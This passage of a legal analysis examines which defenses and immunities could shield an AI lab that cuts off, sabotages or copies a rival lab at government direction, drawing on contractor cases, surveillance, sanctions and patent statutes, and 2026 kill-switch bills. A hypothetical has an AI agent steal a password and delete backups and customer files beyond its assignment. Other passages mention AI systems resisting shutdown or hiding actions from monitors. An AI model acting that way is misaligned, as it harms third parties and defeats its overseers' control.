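Fluor and the Justice Department had also argued that the Constitution itself bars such suits because it gives only the federal government the power to wage war. Thomas answered by citing cases in which people had recovered damages for wartime acts. In an 1804 case, a Navy captain had seized a Danish ship on the Navy Secretary's orders. Despite his good intentions, the captain had to pay the owner because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorized.

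Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, would have barred the suit. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might have to judge the Afghan First policy, and commanders might have to testify about it. Alito also feared that contractors would weigh military orders against how a jury might judge them years later. Courts might also have to apply Afghan tort law from 2016. Thomas replied that both sides had relied on South Carolina law, and that the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them.

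Alito was probably right that the trial would involve military decisions, but mainly because Fluor's own defense would raise them. The majority's rule is also fairer, since it does not excuse a contractor for disobeying the Army. Even Alito's view would do little to help a lab that attacked an American rival, because he objected to state law governing a base in an active war zone and saw far less risk in a state regulating milk prices at a base in Pennsylvania.

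The vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* explains that Thomas has long been skeptical of preemption because it intrudes on the states, while the three dissenters favor broader preemption. Justices who generally sympathize with business or the military therefore might not vote to displace state law to protect a lab.

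### Reactions and options for Congress

Lawyers disagree about how much *Hencely* changed. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes it as an application of "straightforward preemption principles". Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* objects that *Boyle* protects designs the government merely reviewed and approved, as well as conduct it dictated. That is a fair reading of the test's first condition, which Thomas restated without changing. But his phrase "the very thing" gives plaintiffs a new argument against decisions generous to contractors, such as the one on Agent Orange, where nobody had ordered the companies to use the process that left more dioxin.

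Miller & Chevalier advises contractors to collect evidence that officials approved the contractors' methods of carrying out military policies, and to ask about indemnity for unusually hazardous work. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices.

Congress could change the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes several options:

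- do nothing, and let courts develop the law
- bar suits against contractors over combatant activities, even when the contractor broke its contract, much as Congress has protected contractors in atomic weapons testing
- bar such suits only when the contractor met its obligations, or only when it was following specific commands
- exclude contractors from any protection based on the combatant-activities exception

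None of these would be much help to a lab acting against a rival inside the United States unless Congress defined combatant activities to include domestic cyber operations.

### Lab B's state and federal claims

Preemption cannot defeat a federal claim, so *Boyle* can help Lab A only against Lab B's state-law claims.

| What Lab A does | Lab B's main state claims | Lab B's main federal claims |
|---|---|---|
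| Cuts off computing or model access | Interference with contracts or business; breach of contract | Monopolization |
| Joins a boycott | Interference with contracts or business; state antitrust law | Group boycott under the Sherman Act |
| Breaks in and disables a training run | Trespass to computers; state computer-crime laws that allow private suits | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Copies secret or patented technology | State trade secret law | Defend Trade Secrets Act; patent infringement |

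Defeating the state claims over the break-in and the copying would help Lab A little, because it could still be sued under federal law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers much the same conduct as state trade secret law and allows up to triple damages for willful theft. A suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, which a ruined training run would easily exceed. Lab A might still avoid punitive damages, which some states allow for trespass but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not.

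The defense would matter more if Lab A had only cut off Lab B's service. Monopolization is hard to prove, and Lab B's best tort claim might be interference with its customer contracts. Lab A could add that the Tort Claims Act preserves the government's immunity from claims for interference with contract rights, just as it does for discretionary functions. No court appears to have extended *Boyle* this way, and after *Hencely* Lab A would at least have to show that the government made the decision to cut off service.

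*Boyle* fits the breach-of-contract claim poorly. The duty in that case came from Virginia tort law, whereas Lab A promised the computing service itself.

As under *Yearsley*, an illegal instruction would be a problem for Lab A. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, decided the same month as *Boyle*, the Supreme Court held that officials have no discretion to disobey a specific federal requirement. The Boyle defense protects only discretionary choices, so it would not cover an official's instruction to break into Lab B's systems in violation of the computer-crime statute, and Lab B's trespass claim would probably survive.

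### Specifications when an AI system chooses the steps

If the government does have the power to order the act, Lab A must then show that officials approved reasonably precise specifications, which is harder with AI than with a helicopter.

Conventional software can meet the requirement for precise specifications. If the Pentagon approves a design document that sets out when a program locks a user out, a lawsuit over a lockout challenges the government's choice. A trained AI model has no comparable document, because even its developer does not write down how it will respond to each situation. Officials can still specify the tests the model must pass and the systems it may enter. But if they buy the same model as everyone else, the model looks like a stock product.

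Contracts for such models can be very general. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) quotes a clause in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War that lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law and safety protocols. The clause establishes the permitted uses but specifies almost nothing about how the system should carry them out.

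Suppose the Pentagon hires Lab A to stop one of Lab B's training runs by a certain date. Lab A gives the job to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The agent uses an employee's stolen password, deletes the saved copies of the partly trained model, and also wipes customer files on the same servers.

Whether the specification is precise enough depends on the claim. Lab A has a plausible Boyle defense if Lab B sues for interference with its business because the run stopped, since officials ordered exactly that. If Lab B sues for trespass over the stolen password, it is challenging a method that officials left open, like the choice of machine in New Orleans. Nobody in the government considered the customer files, so the defense should not cover their loss.

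Lab A could not defend itself by arguing that it did not choose those steps either, because the test requires a decision by the government, and Lab A decided to use an agent that would improvise.

Lab A would do better to have officials approve either a list of permitted techniques or each step before the agent takes it. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the lab could propose the steps itself. But if an officer approved 400 steps in two minutes, a judge could call that a rubber stamp. Records of earlier operations might be better evidence. If officials read the logs, saw that the agent tended to delete backups and ordered another operation anyway, Lab A could compare them to the Air Force officers who reordered the parachute cable.

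Lab A must also warn the government about dangers it knows of. If its own tests showed that the agent sometimes enters systems outside its assignment, it would have to tell the Pentagon, since that could easily change an official's mind about using the agent against a civilian company. The duty covers only what the supplier actually knows, which unfortunately gives labs a reason to test less, though officials who understand AI would presumably ask for the test results before approving anything.

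## Immunities Congress has written for surveillance, sanctions and patents

A company relying on the contractor defenses can't be sure how a judge will later read its contract. Congress can remove much of that uncertainty by writing an immunity for a particular kind of act. It has done so for companies that help intelligence agencies, obey economic sanctions, or use someone else's patent or copyright for the government. Of these immunities, only the one for sanctions might protect a lab that cut off a rival's computing, and only if the rival had foreign ties.

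### Warrantless wiretapping and Hepting v. AT&T

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications of people in the United States without court orders. Newspapers revealed the program in December 2005. The next month Tash Hepting and other AT&T customers sued the company in San Francisco for helping the NSA. Mark Klein, a retired technician, described how AT&T sent copies of internet traffic to a secured room in one of its buildings there.

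Federal law already protected phone companies that acted under a court order, or under a written certification from the Attorney General that no court order was required. Without that protection, a company faced enormous damages, because a customer could seek $10,000 or more for an illegal interception and AT&T had millions of customers.

AT&T asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case, arguing in part that companies helping the government have common-law immunity. Walker refused in July 2006. He also denied the company qualified immunity, because he thought no reasonable company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal.

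Congress then gave the phone companies immunity in the FISA Amendments Act, which President Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The Senate Intelligence Committee had argued in a 2007 report that they had acted in good faith and that other companies would hesitate to help in future if these were punished. Opponents replied that the existing rules were clear, and that another phone company, Qwest, had reportedly refused to hand over calling records without a court order. The Senate rejected a compromise that would have let the lawsuits continue against the government instead of the companies.

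### The Attorney General's certification

Under Section 802 of the amended surveillance law, "a civil action may not lie or be maintained" against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General makes the right certification, as JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011) quotes it. The Attorney General must certify one of the following:

- The surveillance court ordered the assistance.
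- The company had a written certification or a national security letter, which is a formal demand for records.
- The company had a directive issued under the surveillance laws.
- The assistance was part of a counterterrorism program that the President authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, and officials had told the company in writing that the program was authorized and "determined to be lawful".
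- The company did not provide the alleged assistance at all.

Congress wrote the fourth ground for the phone companies. It applies if officials told the company in writing that the program had been determined to be lawful, even if it was not. It does not require a particular official to have made that determination, so it covers all the letters sent to the companies. According to the Senate committee, most of them cited the Attorney General's judgment, but one, covering less than 60 days, cited only the White House Counsel's.

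The judge must dismiss the case if "substantial evidence" supports the certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*. The judge can examine classified evidence in private. If the Attorney General asks for secrecy, the public ruling cannot reveal which ground applied, so a customer can lose without learning whether the company helped the NSA.

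Section 802 is an immunity from suit in the strict sense, because it allows an immediate appeal if the judge refuses to dismiss the case. It applies in state and federal courts and stops suits for injunctions as well as damages. A companion section bars states from investigating or penalizing phone companies over their assistance with surveillance. Neither section stops a federal criminal prosecution.

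### The constitutional challenge

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that AT&T qualified for immunity on at least one ground, without disclosing which. The government asked Judge Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss every claim against the phone companies. Its only argument was Section 802, as Walker noted in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009). Walker agreed to dismiss the claims, and the customers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

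Willamette Law Online (2011) lists the customers' three main arguments. The first was that the Attorney General could in effect switch the law on or off for each lawsuit, although the Constitution requires both houses of Congress to pass any change in the law and present it to the President. The second was that Congress had handed over this choice without any standard to guide it. The third was that Congress was telling judges how to decide cases already before them.

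The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected all of these arguments on December 29, 2011. It held that a certification only triggered a rule Congress had already enacted and did not alter the statute. It also held that the statute's purpose of protecting companies that had helped with intelligence work gave the Attorney General enough guidance, because the Supreme Court has never required much guidance. Congress may change the law that applies to pending cases, the court reasoned, as long as judges still decide them, which they did here by reviewing the evidence. The court found no violation of due process, although the customers could not see the secret evidence, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

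The customers could still sue the government. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit allowed such a suit to proceed (Rozenshtein, 2011, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping*). Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) noted that the Justice Department could next argue that the case would expose state secrets. The department did so, and the customers lost that case too after another decade of litigation.

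Other plaintiffs argued that Congress had taken their legal claims, a form of property, without paying for them (Justia's *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al* (2011)). The Ninth Circuit ruled that the trial court had no jurisdiction because claims for such compensation belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In practice, the immunity left customers without compensation from anyone.

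Section 802 would give little protection to a lab that acted against a rival. Lab A would be immune if it hosted Lab B's data and gave it to an intelligence agency under a valid directive. But the remaining grounds for immunity cover orders for surveillance, not orders to slow a company down, and the ground that protected AT&T covers only a program that ended in 2007. A lab might hope that Congress would grant it immunity afterwards, as it did for AT&T. AT&T waited two and a half years for that, even with the President campaigning for it and the memory of September 11 helping its case.

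### Obeying a sanctions order

Most US economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, or forbid Americans to deal in it. Willful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

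50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3) protects companies that comply with orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its first sentence makes compliance a "full acquittance and discharge" of an obligation. For example, a company that pays a debt into a frozen account as ordered no longer owes the money. The second sentence bars liability in any court for anything done or omitted "in good faith" in connection with the Act's administration, or in reliance on the Act or an order under it.

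The IEEPA sanctions shield resembles Section 707 of the Defense Production Act but also requires good faith. It may protect more in two ways. First, Section 707 covers what results from compliance, while the sanctions shield covers good-faith reliance, which could include an honest mistake about how far an order goes. Second, IEEPA has no clause preserving antitrust law, so a company could argue that "liable in any court" covers the Sherman Act. The statute's wording supports this argument, but judges are slow to find antitrust exemptions in general language, so Lab A shouldn't assume it would succeed.

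The wider wording could matter to a company that does more than an order requires, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut off two models for American customers too. Anthropic said it did this "to ensure compliance" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Under the IEEPA shield, a company could argue that it acted in good faith and had little time to sort its users by nationality. But export controls have been based mainly on a separate statute since 2018, so Anthropic probably could not have made that argument.

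### Cutting off a foreign-linked Lab B

In the first test case, if Americans own all of Lab B and no foreigner has an interest in the service, IEEPA gives the President no power to order the cutoff, however dangerous Lab B's work is.

Suppose instead that a Chinese company owns 60 percent of Lab B. The President declares an emergency over foreign control of advanced AI, and the Treasury puts the Chinese company on its sanctions list. Under the Treasury's rules, a business at least half owned by sanctioned parties is treated as sanctioned too. Lab A must therefore stop serving Lab B, and the immunity should protect it from claims for breach of contract or interference with business.

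A smaller foreign stake would make the order easier to challenge, but courts have read "interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. The judges considered who might benefit from the property as well as who held legal title. The government might therefore be able to use such an order against an American lab that it believed was working for foreigners, though a minority investor's expectation of a dividend seems weak evidence of that.

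Lab B would do better suing the Treasury than suing Lab A. IEEPA does not let the President restrict the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders, and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Lab B could argue that a model's answers are also informational material, though the exception fits rented computing less well. The Supreme Court has also enforced the Act's limits, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

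If Lab B won, it would get its service back, but probably no money from Lab A for the months without it. Unlike Section 707, the sanctions shield has no express provision for orders that a court later strikes down, but protecting good faith would achieve little if the company also had to be right about the order's validity.

If Lab A had wanted Lab B gone, the main dispute would be whether Lab A acted in good faith. A judge would probably ask whether it honestly believed the order required the cutoff, rather than whether it welcomed the order. Lab A would struggle to show good faith if it had ended the service a week before the order, refused to restore it after the Treasury issued a license, or given officials false information about Lab B's owners to get Lab B sanctioned.

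### Patents and copyright in government work

Congress solved a similar problem for patents during the First World War. A 1910 law let patent owners sue the government, but in 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that owners could also sue the government's contractors. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that manufacturers were becoming reluctant to take war contracts. Congress changed the law within months. The Supreme Court wrote in *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928) that the change relieved contractors "from liability of every kind" for infringing patents while making things for the government.

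The current patent immunity is 28 U.S.C. § 1498. If a company uses a patented invention for the government and with its "authorization or consent", the patent owner's only remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner cannot get damages from the company or an injunction against it. In a suit between two companies, courts treat Section 1498 as a defense to liability. A similar rule covers copyright.

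The company does not have to act in good faith. It can know about the patent, ask for a license, be refused and use the invention anyway. This resembles eminent domain, the government's power to take land if it pays for it.

The government often consents through a standard contract clause. The usual version covers inventions in the products the agency accepts, and methods the contractor must use to follow the contract's specifications or a contracting officer's written instructions. A broader version for research contracts covers any invention used in the work. Consent can also be implied. In *IRIS Corp. v. Japan Airlines* (2014), an airline with no relevant contract was protected when it scanned passports in a way that allegedly infringed a patent, because federal law required it to check them.

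### Copying Lab B's method

In the fourth test case, suppose first that Lab B has patented the method, the agency pays Lab A $500 million for the system, and a fair royalty is 5 percent. Lab B can collect $25 million from the United States. In an ordinary patent suit, a judge could triple that amount for deliberate infringement and order Lab A to stop using the method.

Lab A is protected only for its government work, so if it sells the same system to banks, Lab B can sue over those sales in the usual way. If the contract leaves the method open and Lab A uses Lab B's patented method only because it is cheaper, the narrower consent clause might not cover that use unless the method becomes part of the delivered product. If Lab A promised to indemnify the government, as many contracts for commercial products require, Lab A ends up paying even though Lab B sues the United States.

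Section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, and much of what a leading lab would want to copy is secret. Lab A can learn a patented method by reading the patent, which is public. To learn a secret training method, it may have to hire away a Lab B employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality, or get into Lab B's systems. Lab B could then sue Lab A under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That Act exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by a government entity, but does not mention the government's contractors. Lab B might also seek compensation from the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

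Model weights, the billions of numbers that a training run produces, are probably outside Section 1498 too. They are not an invention in themselves, though using them may involve a patented method. Copyright is doubtful because American law requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the numbers. The developer could argue that its engineers' choices supply enough authorship, but no court has settled the point. If Lab B convinced a judge that it held a copyright in the weights, Lab A could invoke Section 1498 in its defense. Lab B would be better off relying on trade secret and computer-crime law, because Section 1498 does not protect Lab A from claims under those laws.

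### What each statute requires and who pays

The three statutes make different choices about the company's motives and about the victim's losses.

| | Surveillance (Section 802) | Sanctions (IEEPA) | Patents and copyright (Section 1498) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attorney General's certification to the court | Order or rule under the Act, or reliance on the Act | Use for the government with its authorization or consent |
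| Company's good faith | Not required | Required | Not required |
| State-law claims | Barred, along with state investigations of phone companies | Apparently barred, by the words "in any court" | Not covered; a state trade secret claim can continue |
| Compensation for the victim | None | None in the Act | Reasonable compensation from the United States |

The patent model is the fairest to the victim, and it gives officials a reason to consider the cost before they authorize anything. It would be harder to apply to a cutoff of computing, because a court can estimate the price of a patent license from similar licenses, but six months' delay in a race to build a better AI model has no obvious market price. The surveillance model is the safest for the company, but it depends on whether an Attorney General, possibly one in a later administration, is willing to certify.

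### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two proposals from 2026 would create formal powers to halt AI systems, which raises the question of whether a company would be protected for obeying. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and would require them to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down.

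The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after a "covered incident". These include an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in losses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred.

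A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill does not protect a company that complies. Customers who lost service could sue, and the company would have to rely on general law. Contract law usually excuses a party when a government order prevents it from performing, sometimes even if the order turns out to be invalid, as long as the party acted in good faith. A valid federal order would override conflicting state tort law. These are decent defenses, but a customer could point out that Congress has written immunities into other laws and not into this bill.

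The Secretary could also order a company to suspend a particular user, including a rival, who poses a risk of an incident or of breaking the law. If Lab B built its products on Lab A's model and an incident involving that model had occurred, the Secretary could order Lab A to suspend Lab B's account. Lab A could show a judge the binding order but would have no statutory immunity. The bill would not authorize orders to end ordinary data-center rental or to break into Lab B's systems, because the company has to act on its own AI system.

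### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft proposal in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the proposal would let one federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

The Commerce Department would have to request the suspension and show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the proposal would not replace export controls or other national security powers, so the final wording would need to specify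 which orders the government could still issue.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would owe Commerce no deference and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer and its users. These requirements make a dangerous model harder to stop. They would also put a company that obeys a suspension in a stronger position against its customers than the Kill Switch Act would, because a judge would already have heard the evidence and weighed the customers' losses.

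Anthropic's draft bill does not appear to add an immunity. Cimino, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that the bill preserves the role of state common law on liability and that its risk threshold "does not absolve companies of liability". Anthropic (2026) took the same position in the June policy framework behind the draft, writing that compliance with federal rules "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

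That principle makes sense when an AI system has injured someone, because a developer that met the federal minimum may still have been careless. It is less persuasive when a customer sues a developer for obeying a shutdown order. Congress could limit the immunity to losses caused by the shutdown, so that people injured by the AI system could still sue.

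## Official permission without a statute behind it

If Congress has not granted immunity for what the government wants a lab to do, the lab may have only an official's assurance that it can go ahead. An official cannot permit what a statute forbids unless some law gives the official that power. In limited circumstances, though, an official's permission is a defense to a criminal charge, and judges dislike punishing people who believed what the government told them. Permission is much less useful against a lawsuit by a rival.

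### Three claims in a criminal case

A defendant who blames the government for a crime may be making any of three claims:

- Public authority: the defendant broke the law knowingly, but an official who had the power to authorize the act did so. A police informant who buys drugs on an agent's instructions is the usual example.
- Entrapment by estoppel: an official told the defendant that the act was legal, the defendant reasonably relied on that advice, and a prosecution would be unfair. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Edward H. Light* uses this definition.
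- Mistaken belief in authority: the official seemed to have the power to authorize the act but did not.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2055 Public Authority Defense*, prosecutors accept public authority as a defense only if the official had actual authority. A defendant's mistaken belief that the official had it is not enough. A lab that broke the law because a White House aide asked it to would often have only that belief.

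Companies can raise entrapment by estoppel as a defense when the government has misled them about the law. The Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation discharged waste into the Monongahela River at a time when the Army Corps of Engineers read an 1899 law as forbidding only discharges that affected navigation. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court read the law more strictly than the Corps had, but held that the company could try to prove that the Corps had misled it.

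A written legal opinion would therefore protect a lab better than a request would. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute CIA interrogators who had followed its earlier legal advice in good faith, even though the department had since withdrawn that advice. The opinion should come from the federal officials responsible for the statute, because a governor's lawyer can't give reliable advice about a federal crime.

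### The break-in at Dr. Fielding's office

The main precedent for mistaken belief comes from the Nixon administration. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg released the Pentagon Papers, a classified report on the Vietnam War. As Lewis recounts in *United States v. Barker*, a White House unit investigating the leak wanted a psychological profile of Ellsberg. Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Dr. Fielding, declined to talk to the FBI, so the unit decided to break into his office.

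E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer working for the White House, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez for the burglary. Both had worked for the CIA, and Barker had served under Hunt before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A jury convicted Barker and Martinez of conspiring to violate Fielding's constitutional rights. They appealed because the trial judge had not let them argue that they relied in good faith on Hunt's apparent authority.

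They won 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Barker* (1976), but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Malcolm Wilkey would have accepted a mistaken belief in Hunt's authority as a defense if the facts made the belief reasonable and a plausible legal theory supported it. Judge Robert Merhige relied on something closer to entrapment by estoppel, since Hunt had in effect assured the men that the operation was legal. Judge Harold Leventhal dissented, arguing that a mistake about the law does not excuse a burglary.

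On the same day, the court upheld the conviction of John Ehrlichman, the presidential adviser who had approved a covert operation to see Ellsberg's file. Even a senior White House official could not authorize the burglary. At most, *Barker* helps outsiders who had good reason to think an official had that authority. Wilkey was concerned about ordinary citizens whom officials ask for help, and an AI company with its own legal department would have trouble presenting itself as one.

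### Later cases on actual authority

Other courts have not followed Wilkey. Officers arrested a man named Sariles at the border with almost 100 kilograms of marijuana, and he claimed to be acting on the apparent authority of local law enforcement. In 2011 the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because the defense requires actual authority. A table of cases from the law firm Holland & Knight lists rulings in five other circuits that agree with the Fifth, and only one judge, in the D.C. Circuit, who accepted apparent authority.

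The court in *Sariles* traced the defense to the common law, under which an official's otherwise illegal acts were not crimes if they fell within the official's duties. This origin explains why the defense requires actual authority. A private helper relies on the official's legal power, so the defense fails if the official had none.

Actual authority does not have to be written down. Michael Fulcher, an inmate in Virginia, and two relatives claimed that he had been working undercover for agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when they committed drug and money-laundering offenses. The Fourth Circuit required actual authority, as it did again in *United States v. Mario Wair*, but it upheld an order for a new trial in Fulcher's case. Prosecutors then asked the trial court to reinstate the verdict (Kiser 2002, *United States v. Fulcher*). According to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v.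 Fulcher*, the judge let the defendants argue that the agents had given implied authority, although the government objected that the agents had no such authority to give.

An FBI agent can authorize an informant to take part in some crimes, within the Attorney General's guidelines. Those guidelines have long barred agents from using informants for searches that agents could not legally make themselves, such as breaking and entering. The same principle would apply to an official who wanted Lab A to enter Lab B's systems.

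A President's permission would not necessarily protect a company either. Some defendants charged over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol argued that President Trump had authorized their conduct, and judges rejected the argument because a President cannot waive criminal laws. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave Presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts but did not extend it to private people who carry out a President's wishes.

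Even a doubtful public authority defense can give a defendant some leverage when the evidence is secret. Prosecutors accused James Giffen, an American banker, of paying tens of millions of dollars in bribes to leaders of Kazakhstan. Giffen claimed that US intelligence agencies knew about and approved his activities there. The trial judge allowed the defense, and the government appealed. In *United States v. Giffen* (2006), the Second Circuit dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction but doubted that the defense was valid. After years of fighting over classified documents, Giffen pleaded guilty to a minor tax offense in 2010 and avoided prison.

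### The government exception in the computer-crime statute

A lab accused of hacking might not need any of these defenses, because section 1030(f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement agencies and federal intelligence agencies. The exemption also applies to civil claims, because a victim can sue only over conduct that the Act prohibits.

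Few courts have interpreted this exception, and it is unclear whether it covers a private company working for an agency. It arguably does, because agencies act through people, and a contractor under an agency's direction is carrying out the agency's activity. Intelligence agencies also use contractors for much technical work, and Congress probably did not intend to criminalize what those contractors do.

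The opposing reading is that only agencies are protected, because Congress mentioned only them, whereas in the wiretap law it also protected companies that assist them. Members of Congress have also proposed letting companies hack back against attackers in limited ways, most recently in a 2019 bill that did not pass. The bill would have been less necessary if a willing agency could approve such intrusions. The broader reading seems right for a contractor that an agency controls closely, but much less convincing for a company that runs its own operation after an official approves the idea.

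Under either reading, some other law must authorize the activity. In January 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware called PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers, using a method that a French security company had helped identify. The FBI had first obtained warrants from a federal court.

In the third test case, Lab A would have trouble finding any such authorization. A warrant allows agents to search for or seize things connected to a crime, and Lab B hasn't committed one. The Pentagon as a whole is neither a law enforcement agency nor an intelligence agency, though parts of it, such as the NSA, are. Laws on military cyber operations mainly concern foreign adversaries. Officials might call disabling a dangerous training run "protective", but that word describes a type of activity and does not authorize it.

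Lab A might argue instead that it honestly believed the government had authorized the entry, and so lacked criminal intent. This would probably fail, because liability under the statute depends on whether Lab A had permission to use the computer, and Lab A would have known that Lab B had not given any.

### The TikTok letters

Officials can also promise not to enforce a law, as Attorney General Pam Bondi did for companies that dealt with TikTok. A 2024 statute barred app stores and internet hosting companies from supporting the video app after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so an app store that served all of them could in theory have owed $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect.

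President Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, a period he later extended several times. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores in February, after Bondi wrote to them. In letters made public in July through a freedom-of-information request, Bondi told Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others that they had broken no law and faced no liability. In later letters, she added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period covered.

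Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the President's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the statute should not be read to limit the President's powers in those areas. A President does have some foreign affairs powers that Congress cannot take away, such as recognizing foreign governments.

Critics thought this went far beyond ordinary leniency. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, pointed out that earlier Presidents had used their enforcement discretion aggressively but had not suspended a law entirely or excused violations in advance. Others compared the letters to the power English kings claimed until 1689 to dispense with laws. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried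 out includes such a power.

The critics have the better argument. Congress regulates foreign commerce, and it had already weighed the national security concerns when it passed the law. But the critics could not easily bring the matter to court, because only the Attorney General could enforce the penalties and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law.

A later Attorney General could still seek civil penalties. The government generally has five years to do so, so claims over the first violations will not expire until January 2030, a year after the next President takes office. The companies would answer that Bondi had given up the claims and had told them their conduct was legal. The second answer is probably stronger, for the same reason the chemical company had a defense in 1973. They could have trouble with the first, because courts seldom hold the government to promises its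 officials had no power to make. A company that needed a letter about an $850 billion penalty might also struggle to show that it had no doubts about the law.

A similar letter would protect Lab A much less. Only the Attorney General could enforce the TikTok penalties, but Lab B and state attorneys general can sue under the Sherman Act without the Justice Department's approval. Lab B could also sue over a break-in.

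The Justice Department has a more regular procedure for antitrust questions. A company can describe a plan and request a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The department reserves the right to change its mind, but according to its regulations it has never brought criminal charges after a company fully disclosed its plan. Such a letter would be a great help to a lab worried about prison terms for its executives, but the lab would still have to defend itself if Lab B sued.

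### Pardons

Unlike a letter, a pardon binds later administrations, but it has to come after the offense. A President who wanted Lab A to break into Lab B's systems could only promise a pardon beforehand, and no court would enforce the promise.

Companies can apparently receive pardons. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned the company that ran the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The company had pleaded guilty to a federal offense and been fined $100 million. This seems to have been the first pardon of a company.

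A pardon covers only federal offenses, so state prosecutors could still charge Lab A under a state computer-crime law. Lab A might argue that states cannot punish people for carrying out federal duties, but that defense also applies only if federal law authorized the act.

Lab B could still sue for damages, since a President cannot forgive a debt that one company owes another. If Lab B obtained an injunction and Lab A disobeyed it, the judge could impose daily fines until Lab A complied. A pardon would not stop those fines, because they are meant to help Lab B, not to punish a crime. A pardon could even help Lab B gather evidence, because an executive who no longer faces prosecution may lose the right to refuse to answer questions about the break-in.

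### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon's contractors received an order that turned out to have no statute behind it. On February 27, after Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon's ultimatum, President Trump directed every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

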